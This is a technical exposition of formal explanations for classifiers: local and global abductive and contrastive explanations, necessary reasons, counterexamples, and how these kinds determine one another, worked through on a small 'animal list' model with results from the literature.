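For (0, 0, 1, 2) in the animal list, x1=0 is a global necessary reason, since no animal with gills gets class 1. The current length, x4=2, is not even a local necessary reason, because (0, 0, 1, 0) also has class 1. The middle length, x4=1, is a credulous sufficient reason. Contrastive explanations are also credulous sufficient reasons when they include the new values, as are the results of nearly all existing counterfactual tools. A global sufficient reason is the weak form of a global contrastive explanation. If all features have two values, a set of features passes PyXAI's flip test exactly when the corresponding part of the instance is a local necessary reason.

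Amgoud and Cooper suggest that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people best because they are fewer and more compact. They base this on earlier findings that people like short explanations, not on a test of the five types.

One impossibility result is that no method can satisfy Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together. For example, the animal (0, 0, 1, 1) has class 0. Any partial assignment that guarantees class 1 must include x1=0, because animals with gills always get class 0. But this animal already has x1=0, so the value isn't new, as Novelty requires. The guarantee has to include a value that stays the same as well as one that changes.

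### Adding what must stay the same

The "conjunctive" counterfactual explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues propose does this. It has three parts: a set Y of features to change, a witness w that supplies their new values, and a support S of other features that keep their original values. The witness agrees with the instance v outside Y, and the three parts must satisfy

∀x [ (xᵢ = wᵢ for every i in Y) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) ≠ c ]

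For (0, 0, 1, 1), we can take Y = {4}, w = (0, 0, 1, 0) and S = {1}. This means that if the animal had the shortest length and still had no gills, the classifier would assign it class 1, whatever its teeth and beak.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the sets Y that can appear in such an explanation are exactly the contrastive explanations, with or without minimality and with or without a target class. One direction is almost trivial, because any contrastive explanation has a witness, and putting all the unchanged features into the support gives a formula that covers only that witness. The new notion therefore picks out the same features as contrastive explanations do. Its value depends on finding a small support, so that the guarantee covers more inputs.

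Their method is to explain the witness. They show that if Y is subset-minimal, the witness has a local abductive explanation that contains all of Y, and the remaining features in it can serve as the support. The proof takes any set of features that is sufficient for the witness's class. Starting from the original input, it changes only the features of Y that belong to this set. The result has the witness's values on the whole sufficient set, so it has the witness's class. If the set omitted a feature of Y, this smaller change would already have altered the class, and Y would not be minimal. The argument in fact shows that *every* abductive explanation of the witness contains Y. (Another of their propositions says that no such explanation lies within Y. This holds only for proper subsets, since in one of their own examples the two sets are equal.)

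To find the support for (0, 0, 1, 1), one fixes all four features at the witness's values, (0, 0, 1, 0), and tries to free each one except x4. Freeing x1 allows gills and therefore class 0, so x1 must stay fixed. Teeth and beak can vary without affecting the class, so the result is {1, 4} and the support is {1}.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets, using boosted trees and small neural networks. Contrastive explanations were far shorter than abductive ones:

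| Average number of features | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Local abductive explanation | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Local contrastive explanation (Y) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Support (S) | 8.2 | 20.6 |

The median contrastive explanation had only one feature for both the trees and the networks. Y and its support S together averaged about 10 features for the trees and 23 for the networks, slightly more than an abductive explanation, but a user has to change only the features in Y.

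For the boosted trees, finding a conjunctive explanation took about two seconds on average. Listing all the closest inputs, as the Stalnaker–Lewis account requires, did not finish within five minutes for 428 of the predictions. For the rest, the median number of closest inputs was 19 and the maximum was 17,697.

The researchers also compared their explanations with single alternative inputs from three other tools. In 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks, their explanations contained no more features than DiCE, the closest competitor, had changed. They caution against treating this as a general ranking, since DiCE was faster on the trees and another tool minimizes the total amount of change rather than the number of features. When they computed an abductive explanation for each of DiCE's alternative inputs, it omitted at least one changed feature in 23% of cases for the trees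 and 9% for the networks, which by the argument above means that DiCE had changed more than it needed to.

The guarantee extended much further beyond the witness for the trees than for the networks. For the trees, an average of 58% of the features were free to take any value, or 49% counting only features that the model uses. For the networks, the average was 17%, and in 22% of cases no feature was free, so the explanation covered a single input. Choosing witnesses further from the boundary between classes reduced the share of such cases to 12%. On these networks, a conjunctive explanation often guarantees little more than an ordinary counterfactual does.

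## Global abductive explanations: conditions that guarantee a class

A global abductive explanation answers the question of what is enough to make a model predict a given class. The question comes with a class c but no instance. The answer is a partial assignment p, such as "no gills and many teeth", that satisfies

∀x [ x agrees with p → κ(x) = c ]

If p meets this condition, it is a weak global abductive explanation for c. It is a global abductive explanation if removing any value from it would also remove the guarantee. In logic, such a p is a prime implicant of the statement "κ(x) = c".

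A bare set of features can't answer this question, because no instance supplies the values. In the animal list, the set {x1, x4} guarantees class 1 if x1=0 and x4=2, guarantees class 0 if x1=1 and x4=2, and guarantees nothing if x1=0 and x4=1, because the class then depends on the animal's teeth. (Some authors do use "global" for a bare feature set, but theirs must be sufficient at every input, whatever its values.)

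Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced the notion in 2019, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, as an "absolute explanation". They already used "global" for explanations that hold throughout the feature space but take their values from one particular instance. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (Amgoud, 2021) calls the same thing an "argument pro" a class. Marques-Silva's survey calls it a "global abductive explanation". Ordyniak and colleagues also use that name, but again without requiring minimality.

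### All the explanations of the animal list

The animal list has 108 partial assignments. Of these, 42 guarantee class 0, 24 guarantee class 1, and the other 42 guarantee neither. Only five of the 66 that guarantee a class are subset-minimal:

| Global abductive explanation | Class | Inputs that agree with it | Inputs that agree with no other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1=1} | 0 | 12 | 10 |
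| {x2=0, x4=1} | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| {x1=0, x2=1} | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| {x1=0, x4=0} | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| {x1=0, x4=2} | 1 | 4 | 2 |

No explanation is missing. Any condition that guarantees class 1 must contain x1=0, because an animal with gills always gets class 0. It must also exclude the combination of few teeth and the middle length, by fixing x2 at 1 or x4 at 0 or 2. A condition that guarantees class 0 must either contain x1=1 or require both few teeth and the middle length, because animals without gills get class 0 only with that combination.

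Marques-Silva lists four of these five conditions and omits {x1=0, x4=2}. This must be an oversight, since his example of a local explanation shows that these two values guarantee class 1. Without this condition, the list would not cover (0, 0, 1, 2), the instance he uses throughout.

A single explanation usually covers only part of a class. For example, {x1=0, x2=1} covers six of the ten inputs with class 1. But the complete list of explanations describes the class exactly, because an input gets class c if and only if it agrees with at least one explanation for c. By definition, an input that agrees with an explanation for c gets class c. Amgoud states the converse as a proposition. Any input with class c has at least one local abductive explanation, which is a set of features, and adding the input's values for those features gives a global explanation that the input agrees with. So a class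 has at least one explanation if and only if the model predicts it for some input.

The guarantee must hold for every input in the feature space, not only for those in a dataset. Otherwise, conditions for different classes can apply to the same input. Amgoud gives a sample of seven cases in which a person either goes hiking or doesn't. Everyone on vacation has no meeting and goes hiking, and everyone else has a meeting and doesn't hike. In this sample, "not on vacation" is enough for not hiking and "no meeting" is enough for hiking. But someone who is not on vacation and has no meeting satisfies both conditions, and the model can give that person only one class, so at least one of the conditions must be false of the model. New data can also overturn conditions drawn from a sample. In the seven cases, going to a concert but not to an exhibition is enough for not hiking, but Amgoud then adds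 an eighth person who does the same and hikes.

### When several values do equally well

Two of the explanations for class 1, {x1=0, x4=0} and {x1=0, x4=2}, differ only in x4, the length. They are separate because a partial assignment gives each feature it includes exactly one value. If we allow a condition to list several values, they merge into "x1=0, and x4 is 0 or 2", which covers eight inputs. Class 1 then has two explanations instead of three. Marques-Silva mentions this more general form, which researchers have used for decision trees, but keeps to single values for simplicity.

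The choice between single values and sets of values matters more as the domains grow. Suppose length had 100 possible values and the model still treated only one of them differently. With single values, class 1 would have 100 explanations, one for animals with many teeth and one for each of the other 99 lengths. It would still have only two with sets of values, because one set can cover all 99 lengths.

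Conditions that allow sets of values need a stricter notion of minimality. Neither part of {x1=0, x4=0} can be removed, but the condition is narrower than necessary because the guarantee would still hold if x4 could also be 2. A condition that allows sets of values is as weak as possible only if removing any part of it, or allowing another value for any feature in it, would break the guarantee.

### Rules and explanations

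In the animal list, the condition of the rule "if x1=1 then 0" is an explanation as it stands. The condition of "else if x2=1 then 1" does not guarantee class 1, because an animal with many teeth may also have gills, in which case the earlier rule assigns it class 0. Adding the condition that the earlier rule does not apply gives the explanation {x1=0, x2=1}.

Combining a rule's condition with the failure of every earlier rule always gives a condition that guarantees the rule's class, but that condition is often narrower than necessary. For "else if x4=1 then 0", this gives {x1=0, x2=0, x4=1}, which covers two inputs. The x1=0 is unnecessary, and dropping it leaves the explanation {x2=0, x4=1}, which covers four.

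An explanation can also be scattered over several rules. *No silver bullet* (2023), a paper that argues for explaining even "interpretable" models, gives this decision list for five yes-or-no features:

| Rule | Class |
|---|---|
| if x1=0 and x2=0 | 0 |
| else if x1=1, x2=1 and x3=0 | 1 |
| else if x1=x2=x3=x4=x5=1 | 1 |
| else if x1=1, x2=1 and x4=0 | 1 |
| else if x1=1, x2=1 and x5=0 | 1 |
| else | 0 |

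The paper uses it to explain why (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gets class 1. The rule that fires has five conditions, but x1=x2=1 is enough. {x1=1, x2=1} is the only global abductive explanation for class 1, because the four rules for that class together cover every combination of x3, x4 and x5. For class 0, {x1=0} and {x2=0} are each an explanation, although the rule at the top requires both values at once.

Explanations can be hard to read off a decision list because each rule depends on the ones before it, but unordered rules can also have explanations that aren't the condition of any rule. The three-feature rule set gives class 1 if x=1 and y=1, or if x=0 and z=1. Both conditions are global abductive explanations. So is {y=1, z=1}, because an input with these values meets the first condition if x is 1 and the second if x is 0. Neither value is enough alone, since (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have class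 0. The two written conditions already cover every input that agrees with {y=1, z=1}, so we don't need it to describe class 1, but it still guarantees that class.

The rule set has no conditions for class 0, because 0 is the default. A reader has to work out when the rules for class 1 fail to find the explanations for class 0, which are {x=1, y=0}, {x=0, z=0} and {y=0, z=0}.

### How often learned rules fall short

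In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) show when the condition of a rule in an unordered set can serve as an explanation. If no input satisfies both the rule and a rule for another class, the condition guarantees the rule's class. If the rules also contain no redundant parts, the condition is subset-minimal. They state this for explanations of single predictions, but the argument doesn't depend on the instance.

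Part of a condition can be redundant in two ways. The rest of the condition may already imply it, as "weight over 90" implies "weight over 80". Or other rules may give the same class to the inputs this part excludes. For example, one rule requires a size other than 140, although another rule gives the same class when the size is exactly 140.

Siala and colleagues then checked rules that existing tools learn from public datasets. In decision sets from Orange, a data-mining library, about half of the pairs of rules for different classes overlapped. In those from Boomer, 99% did, which Siala and colleagues expected because Boomer is designed to combine many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. When such rules conflict, a further procedure has to choose between their classes, so meeting a rule's condition may no longer guarantee its class.

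The paths of a decision tree can't overlap, but they often contain redundant tests. All 175 classification trees from the library scikit-learn that the researchers could analyze within an hour had tests that other paths made redundant, on average about a third of the tests. Trees from IAI, which looks for optimal trees, had less redundancy. Of these 177 trees, 135 had such tests, and the average share was 10%.

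### How long the complete list can be

The five explanations of the animal list fit in a small table. For other models, the complete list is far too long to read, and parity is the simplest example. Suppose a classifier has n yes-or-no features and gives class 1 if the number of ones is odd. If a partial assignment leaves even one feature open, changing that feature makes an odd number even or an even number odd, and so changes the class. Only a complete assignment guarantees anything. Of the 2ⁿ complete assignments, exactly half have an odd number of ones, because flipping the first feature pairs each odd input with an even one. Class 1 therefore has

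2ⁿ⁻¹ global abductive explanations, each with n values.

For n=3, the explanations are the four inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). For n=10 there are 512 explanations of length 10, and for n=20 there are 524,288 of length 20. Each explanation covers a single input, so together they only list the members of the class.

A decision set for parity has the same problem. If its default class is 0, every condition in it must guarantee class 1, so it too needs 512 complete assignments for ten features. But the list of explanations can also be much longer than the model. One example extends the three-feature rule set, where x determines whether y or z gives the class, to a chain of nine yes-or-no features that picks one of ten others, whose value is the class. This takes only ten rules, but class 1 has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 explanations, one for each nonempty group of the ten features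 the chain can pick. Each explanation sets its whole group to 1 and fixes just enough of the chain to ensure that the choice falls within the group.

### Is a rule-based model its own explanation?

Some researchers argue that a model made of rules needs no further explanation because the model is the explanation. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites psychological studies in which people quickly understood if-then statements, at least those with few conditions, and suggests that a rule list can concisely explain a function's local or global behavior. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) treats the idea that such models explain themselves as a misconception, pointing to the redundancy of paths in decision trees.

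The animal list is hard to improve on as a description of the whole classifier. Its four rules determine the class of all 24 inputs, and the five explanations add nothing to that, so the rules are the better choice for sorting animals by hand. For the chain of nine features, ten rules are clearly better than 1,023 explanations. For parity, both forms are far worse than the description "the number of ones is odd".

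The claim fails when someone treats a rule taken from the model as a fact about the class. "Many teeth means dolphin" is false of the animal list, and "no gills, few teeth and the middle length means no dolphin" wrongly suggests that the gills matter. A reader has to notice that two different rules lead to the same answer to find out whether few teeth and the middle length are always enough to rule out a dolphin. This is easy with four rules, but an average decision set from Orange has 175, and checking those needs a computer. *No silver bullet* suggests that even its own six-rule list might be too hard for the average reader to understand, which is plausible, although the paper's experiments measure redundancy rather than how people read.

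The claim is true for some models. Ignatiev and colleagues use a decision set about whether a customer should wait for a table at a restaurant. It has two rules for "yes", such as waiting if there are some patrons and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes, and three for "no", such as leaving if the wait is over 60 minutes. These five conditions are exactly the global abductive explanations of the two answers. No input satisfies rules for both answers, and no condition has a redundant part. The rules for the same answer also never require opposite values of a feature, as they do in the three-feature rule set with x=1 and x=0, so combining them cannot produce further explanations.

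## Global contrastive explanations: conditions that exclude a class

A global contrastive explanation answers the question of what is enough to stop a model from predicting a given class. Like a global abductive explanation, it is a partial assignment that comes with a class but no instance. A partial assignment p is a weak global contrastive explanation for class c if

∀x [ x agrees with p → κ(x) ≠ c ]

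A set of feature values p that excludes class c is a global contrastive explanation for c if removing any value from p would make it match at least one input in class c. In the animal list, {x1=1} is a global contrastive explanation for class 1, because the model never classifies an animal with gills as a dolphin. The word "for" can mislead, since an explanation for class 1 describes inputs outside class 1.

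A class c has at least one global contrastive explanation unless the model predicts c for every input. As with the other kinds of explanation, we can find one by dropping values from a complete input, but here we start from an input of another class. If the model never predicts c, the empty assignment is the only explanation.

### From "some input" to "every input"

A global contrastive explanation rules out a class for every input that agrees with it, whereas a local one only identifies a set of features that can be changed to alter the class.

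The animal (0, 0, 1, 1) has no gills, few teeth and the middle length, and its class is 0. {4} is a local contrastive explanation because the same animal with the shortest length has class 1. But {x4=0} doesn't exclude class 0, since (1, 0, 0, 0) also has the shortest length and gets class 0 because of its gills. The condition that excludes class 0 is {x1=0, x4=0}. It has to include x1=0, even though this animal has no gills, because it must also hold for other animals.

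Local and global contrastive explanations also use features differently. For (1, 0, 0, 1), which is not a dolphin, the local contrastive explanations {1, 2} and {1, 4} are sets of features to change. The same animal matches two global contrastive explanations for class 1, {x1=1} and {x2=0, x4=1}, which list characteristics it already has. Both kinds can answer "Why is this not a dolphin?" A local answer is that it would have needed, for instance, no gills and many teeth, while a global answer is that it has gills.

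In a proof about Boolean circuits, Ordyniak and colleagues write each of the four kinds of explanation as a logical formula. Three of the formulas restrict the output for every input that agrees with a partial assignment. The global abductive formula requires the output to be c, the global contrastive formula requires it not to be c, and the local abductive formula takes both the assignment's values and the required output from the instance. The local contrastive formula has no such condition because it compares the instance with a single altered input. Ordyniak and colleagues link this to their finding that local contrastive explanations often differ from the other three in how hard they are to compute.

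### Two classes and three

If a model has only two classes, excluding one guarantees the other. The global contrastive explanations for class 0 are then exactly the global abductive explanations for class 1, and vice versa. In the three-feature rule set, {x=1, y=0}, {x=0, z=0} and {y=0, z=0} guarantee class 0, so they are also the global contrastive explanations for class 1.

With three classes, the two notions differ. An example is the decision list "if a=1 then red; else if b=1 then blue; else green", where a and b are yes-or-no features. It classifies both inputs with a=1 as red, (0, 1) as blue and (0, 0) as green.

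| Class | Global abductive explanations | Global contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| red | {a=1} | {a=0} |
| blue | {a=0, b=1} | {a=1} and {b=0} |
| green | {a=0, b=0} | {a=1} and {b=1} |

The condition {a=0} excludes red but guarantees neither blue nor green, because the class still depends on b. {b=0} excludes blue but leaves both red and green possible. Such conditions are useful when one class matters more than the differences among the rest. If a hospital's model sorts patients into "urgent", "routine" and "discharge", a doctor may want to know which conditions exclude "discharge", whichever of the other two the model predicts.

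A condition that guarantees one class excludes all the others, but it may contain more values than it needs to exclude a particular class. For example, {a=0, b=1} guarantees blue and therefore excludes red, but a=0 alone excludes red. Conversely, a condition that excludes every class except one guarantees the remaining class. Each global abductive explanation is therefore made up of global contrastive explanations, one for each of the other classes. For blue, {a=0} excludes red and {b=1} excludes green. Any explanation for blue must contain a part that excludes red and a part that excludes green. Those parts together guarantee blue, so a minimal explanation contains nothing else. Not every combination of contrastive explanations gives an abductive explanation. {b=0} and {b=1} can't hold together, and {a=1, b=1} guarantees red but contains a value that isn't needed to guarantee it.

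Ordyniak and colleagues define their models with two classes and reduce other cases to this one by renaming the class of interest to 1 and all the others to 0. If red becomes 1, then {a=0} guarantees class 0, which now means "blue or green". A global contrastive explanation is thus always a global abductive explanation of a merged class. They leave open whether their algorithms for ensembles, in which several models vote, carry over too. One obstacle is that the renaming can change the prediction when the class with the most votes wins. With three votes for red, two for blue and two for green, the ensemble predicts red, but after the renaming, "not red" wins by four votes to three.

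### Counterexamples

Ignatiev and colleagues introduced these conditions in their 2019 paper on adversarial examples and called them "counterexamples". Each counterexample is a partial assignment that may cover many inputs, although the word usually refers to a single case. They intended counterexamples to generalize adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gives them another class.

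They also describe how to get from one to the other. The method takes all the counterexamples to the instance's class, picks the one closest to the instance, and copies its values into the instance, leaving the other features unchanged. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the counterexample {x1=0, x4=0} differs from the instance only in length. Copying its values gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and this single change switches the class from non-dolphin to dolphin.

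Their definition is ambiguous when there are more than two classes. It requires a counterexample to a class π to entail the prediction ρ, for a class ρ other than π, which seems to mean that ρ must be one particular class. On that reading, {a=0} would not be a counterexample to red, and the longer conditions {a=0, b=1} and {a=0, b=0} would replace it. But an earlier formula in the paper allows the prediction to be any of the other classes, and the proof of their main theorem, that every condition guaranteeing a class conflicts with every condition excluding it, relies on this broader version. Their own example, whether to wait for a restaurant table, has only two classes, so both readings give the same result. They almost certainly intended the broader version, which Marques-Silva adopts in his survey by writing that the class is not c.

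### What every member of the class satisfies

We can also read a global contrastive explanation as a statement about the inputs that do have the class. If every input that agrees with p lies outside class c, then every input in class c must differ from p somewhere:

∀x [ κ(x) = c → x differs from p on at least one feature in p ]

For example, {x1=0, x2=1} (no gills and many teeth) excludes class 0, so every animal in class 0 has gills or few teeth. The "and" becomes "or" because the second condition negates the first.

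In logic, an implicate of a statement is a claim of this "or" form that follows from the statement. It is prime if no stronger claim of the same form also follows. Removing a value from p removes one of the alternatives from the "or" claim and so makes the claim stronger. This means that p is subset-minimal exactly when its negation is a prime implicate of "κ(x) = c". The conditions that exclude class 0 in the animal list and their negations are:

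| Excludes class 0 | True of every animal with class 0 |
|---|---|
| {x1=0, x2=1} | it has gills or few teeth |
| {x1=0, x4=0} | it has gills or is not of the shortest length |
| {x1=0, x4=2} | it has gills or is not of the greatest length |

Together, the three statements on the right describe class 0 exactly. An animal satisfies all three if it has gills, or if it has few teeth and the middle length, and the model gives class 0 to these animals. Such statements describe any class exactly, because an input outside the class meets at least one excluding condition and so violates the corresponding statement.

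Marques-Silva's table of counterexamples to class 0 contains only the first two conditions. The third, {x1=0, x4=2}, is the one missing from his list of conditions that guarantee class 1. By his definition, it is also a counterexample to class 0. Without it, the statements on the right would also fit an animal with no gills, few teeth and the greatest length, even though that animal has class 1.

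The omission probably comes from treating length as a yes-or-no feature. Length has three possible values, and an animal without gills is excluded from class 0 if it has either of the two values other than the middle one. Marques-Silva observes that each counterexample in his table conflicts with each global abductive explanation for class 0, but this check can't reveal a missing entry, because the listed entries pass it whether or not the table is complete.

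He also notes that local contrastive explanations, unlike counterexamples, do not correspond to prime implicates. This is because the existence of one altered input with another class does not establish what all members of a class have in common.

### Global necessary reasons

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, start from what all members of a class have in common. For them, a condition φ is a global necessary reason for class c if

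∀x [ κ(x) = c → x satisfies φ ]

They give the example of a model that grants loans only to men. Being male is then a necessary reason for getting a loan, which reveals a bias. For a condition on a single yes-or-no feature like this one, negating a necessary reason gives a global contrastive explanation for the same class, and vice versa. Here, that explanation is being female.

Longer conditions differ in form because the negation of a global contrastive explanation joins alternatives with "or", whereas Calautti and colleagues join comparisons with "and". A comparison states that a feature has or lacks a given value, or that two features are equal or unequal. Suppose a model with yes-or-no features gives class 1 exactly when x=y and z=1. Then "x=y and z=1" is a single global necessary reason that describes the class completely. The corresponding global contrastive explanations are {x=0,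 y=1}, {x=1, y=0} and {z=0}.

Minimality also works in the opposite direction for necessary reasons. Removing values improves an excluding condition because it then covers more inputs, while a necessary reason improves as one adds comparisons, because it then fits the class more tightly. The empty condition is always a necessary reason, but a useless one. Calautti and colleagues therefore call a reason minimal if as few inputs as possible satisfy it. They prove that counting these inputs and comparing the sets of inputs by inclusion select the same minimal reasons. All minimal reasons for a class are also equivalent, since joining two that were not equivalent with "and" would give a tighter one.

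Allowing only "and" can leave a class with no informative condition, as the three-feature rule set shows. The inputs with class 1 are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Each feature is 0 in some of them and 1 in others, and each pair of features is equal in some and unequal in others. No comparison holds for all four, so the only global necessary reason is the empty condition. The prime implicates together describe the class exactly: x=0 or y=1; x=1 or z=1; y=1 or z=1. Calautti and colleagues exclude "or" because, with unrestricted use of it, a condition could list every member of the class, which would be unreadable. This justifies limiting the number of alternatives, but a statement with two of them is still readable.

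The restriction does make the reasons easier to find. Calautti and colleagues prove that a necessary reason fails to be minimal exactly when some single comparison is also a necessary reason and doesn't follow from the first. With n features, only n² + n comparisons are neither always true nor always false, or 110 for ten features. To find a minimal reason, one can therefore start from the empty condition and keep adding comparisons that hold throughout the class.

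How hard this is depends on the model. Calautti and colleagues studied three types, all with yes-or-no features and two classes:

| Model | Checking a necessary reason | Checking that it is also minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold | logarithmic memory | logarithmic memory |
| Binary decision diagram, a decision tree whose branches may rejoin | NL-complete | NL-complete |
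| Multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network | co-NP-complete | Dᴾ-complete |

For the first two types, a minimal reason can be found in polynomial time. For neural networks, one input that has the class but violates the condition is enough to refute a necessary reason, but no known method is always fast at confirming that no such input exists. Checking minimality also requires showing that certain inputs do exist, because each further comparison must be ruled out by an input. Calautti and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, which often handle such problems well in practice.

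Their reasons have the same logical form as Amgoud and Cooper's global necessary reasons, such as having no gills for the class "dolphin". However, Amgoud and Cooper's reasons contain only feature values and must be true of a particular instance.

### A contrast between two formulas

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, use the phrase "global contrastive explanation" for something else. Their question is how two properties differ, rather than what rules one of them out. The input is a pair of formulas, φ and ψ, and the output is three formulas: θ for what is distinctive of φ, θ′ for what is distinctive of ψ, and χ for what they share. These must satisfy

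θ ∧ χ ≡ φ ∧ ¬ψ and θ′ ∧ χ ≡ ¬φ ∧ ψ

The three formulas must also be as short as possible in total, and among the shortest solutions, χ must be as long as possible. This moves common content out of the two distinctive parts.

Their example compares "exactly two of p, q and r are true" with "exactly one of them is true". The distinctive part of the first is that at least two are true, and the distinctive part of the second is that at least two are false. They share the condition that at least one is true and at least one is false.

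To compare two classes of a model, one uses a formula for each class. In the color list, blue is "a=0 and b=1" and green is "a=0 and b=0". They share a=0 and differ in b. The global contrastive explanations for blue, as Ordyniak and colleagues define them, are {a=1} and {b=0}. The condition a=1 rules out blue, but it doesn't help distinguish blue from green because neither class contains an input with a=1.

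If a model has only two classes, nothing informative can be true of both, because together they contain every input. The shared part is then empty, and θ is the shortest description of the class. Geibinger and colleagues require descriptions in propositional logic to be "or" statements joined by "and", so each statement in the shortest one is a prime implicate. For class 1 of the three-feature rule set, the shortest description is "x=0 or y=1" and "x=1 or z=1". These statements negate two of the three global contrastive explanations for class 1. The third, {y=0, z=0}, also excludes the class, but its negation follows from the other two statements, so the shortest description omits it.

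Finding the shortest contrast is harder than checking a single excluding condition. Geibinger and colleagues show that deciding whether a contrast of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above co-NP, because it requires searching for candidate formulas and verifying a claim about every input for each one. Their notion of contrast also differs from a "global contrastive reason", a single set of features that must work for every input.

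## How the four kinds of explanation determine one another

All four kinds of explanation describe the same function. If we have the complete list of either global kind for a class, we can work out the other global list and both kinds of local explanation for every instance of that class. This follows from four statements. Ignatiev and colleagues proved the one relating the two global kinds in 2019, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved the one relating the two local kinds in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. Marques-Silva states in words how local abductive explanations relate to global ones. Below, we use the definitions to derive the fourth, which turns global contrastive explanations into local ones.

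### The two local kinds

A set of features X is not sufficient for an instance exactly when some input agrees with the instance on X but has another class. Such an input differs from the instance only outside X, so it is a witness for the remaining features, F ∖ X, where F is the set of all features. Therefore

X is sufficient ⟺ F ∖ X is not a weak local contrastive explanation.

In the animal list, (1, 0, 0, 1) has gills, few teeth, no beak and the middle length, and its class is 0. The set {2, 4} is sufficient, so no change to the gills and beak can turn this animal into a dolphin. The set {2} is not sufficient, so some change to the other three features can turn it into a dolphin. For example, changing the gills and length gives (0, 0, 0, 0), which has class 1.

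A sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing only features outside the sufficient set could change the class. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every contrastive explanation must be sufficient. If it weren't, the features outside it would form a weak contrastive explanation, which would contain a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the local abductive explanations. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

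The contrastive explanations of (1, 0, 0, 1) are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. A set that hits both must contain either feature 1 or both 2 and 4, which gives the abductive explanations {1} and {2, 4}. A set that hits both of those must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 4, which gives the contrastive explanations again.

The two lists can have very different lengths. Suppose a model has ten pairs of binary features and predicts class 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. If all 20 features are 1, there are ten abductive explanations, one for each pair. Changing the class requires a 0 in every pair, so a contrastive explanation contains one feature from each pair, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such explanations.

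The duality also helps to find minimum explanations. Since the sufficient sets are the hitting sets of all the contrastive explanations, a smallest hitting set is a minimum abductive explanation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), computing it this way is often faster than searching for it directly. Even a partial list of contrastive explanations gives a lower bound on its size. For example, if no two of three contrastive explanations share a feature, every abductive explanation must contain at least three features.

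Ignatiev and colleagues point out that the duality holds only for contrastive explanations that allow any other class, not for targeted ones. For example, Amgoud and Cooper's outing classifier chooses the beach on a hot day with a friend who likes reading, and {temperature} is the only abductive explanation. Getting the mountain instead requires changing both temperature and activity, but {temperature, activity} is not a minimal hitting set of {temperature}. We can restore the duality by asking what guarantees "not the mountain" rather than "the beach". Hot weather alone guarantees this, and so does a friend who likes reading, so the abductive explanations are {temperature} and {activity}, whose only minimal hitting set is {temperature, activity}.

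### From global conditions to one instance

The local abductive explanations of an instance are exactly the global abductive explanations of its class that are consistent with the instance. If we attach the instance's values to a set of features, the resulting partial assignment guarantees the class exactly when the set is sufficient, because both conditions concern the same inputs. Dropping a feature from the set also drops its value from the assignment, so if one is subset-minimal, the other is too. Marques-Silva calls the local explanations the prime implicants that are consistent with the instance, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly describes them as all the irreducible rules that predict the class and are consistent with the input.

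The global abductive explanations for class 0 in the animal list are {x1=1} and {x2=0, x4=1}. The animal (1, 0, 0, 1) agrees with both, so its local abductive explanations are the feature sets {1} and {2, 4}.

To find the local contrastive explanations for an instance of class c, we compare it with the conditions that exclude c. The instance can't meet any of these conditions, so it disagrees with each one on at least one feature. Each condition therefore gives a set of features on which the instance disagrees with it, and the subset-minimal sets among these are the local contrastive explanations.

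Copying the values of any global contrastive explanation q for c into the instance gives an input that agrees with q, so its class is not c. This input differs from the instance only on the features where the instance disagrees with q. Every such disagreement set is therefore a weak local contrastive explanation.

We still have to show that every local contrastive explanation is a disagreement set. Let Y be a local contrastive explanation, and let w be a witness for it. The complete input w has a class other than c, so we can drop values from it until we reach a global contrastive explanation q. The instance can disagree with q only on features in Y, because it has the same values as w everywhere else. This disagreement set is a weak contrastive explanation contained in Y, so it equals Y because Y is minimal. Discarding the disagreement sets that aren't minimal therefore leaves exactly the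 local contrastive explanations.

For (1, 0, 0, 1), the comparison gives:

| Condition that excludes class 0 | Features on which the animal disagrees |
|---|---|
| {x1=0, x2=1} | {1, 2} |
| {x1=0, x4=0} | {1, 4} |
| {x1=0, x4=2} | {1, 4} |

Two different global conditions lead to {1, 4} because a set of features doesn't record which new length the animal would need.

The input (1, 1, 1) in the three-feature rule set shows why we need the step that discards larger sets. Its class is 1, and it agrees with two of the three conditions that guarantee this class, {x=1, y=1} and {y=1, z=1}. Its abductive explanations are therefore {x, y} and {y, z}. The conditions that exclude class 1 give:

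| Condition that excludes class 1 | Disagreement set | Local contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {x=1, y=0} | {y} | yes |
| {x=0, z=0} | {x, z} | yes |
| {y=0, z=0} | {y, z} | no, because it contains {y} |

The condition {y=0, z=0} is minimal as a global statement, since dropping z=0 would admit the input (0, 0, 1), which has class 1. But x is 1 in our instance, so the class depends only on y, and changing z is unnecessary. The remaining sets, {y} and {x, z}, are the minimal hitting sets of {x, y} and {y, z}, as expected.

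This translation resembles the 2019 paper's method for finding an adversarial example, which copies the nearest counterexample's values into the instance. If distance is the number of changed features, that method finds a minimum contrastive explanation. Keeping all the minimal disagreement sets, not just a smallest one, gives every contrastive explanation.

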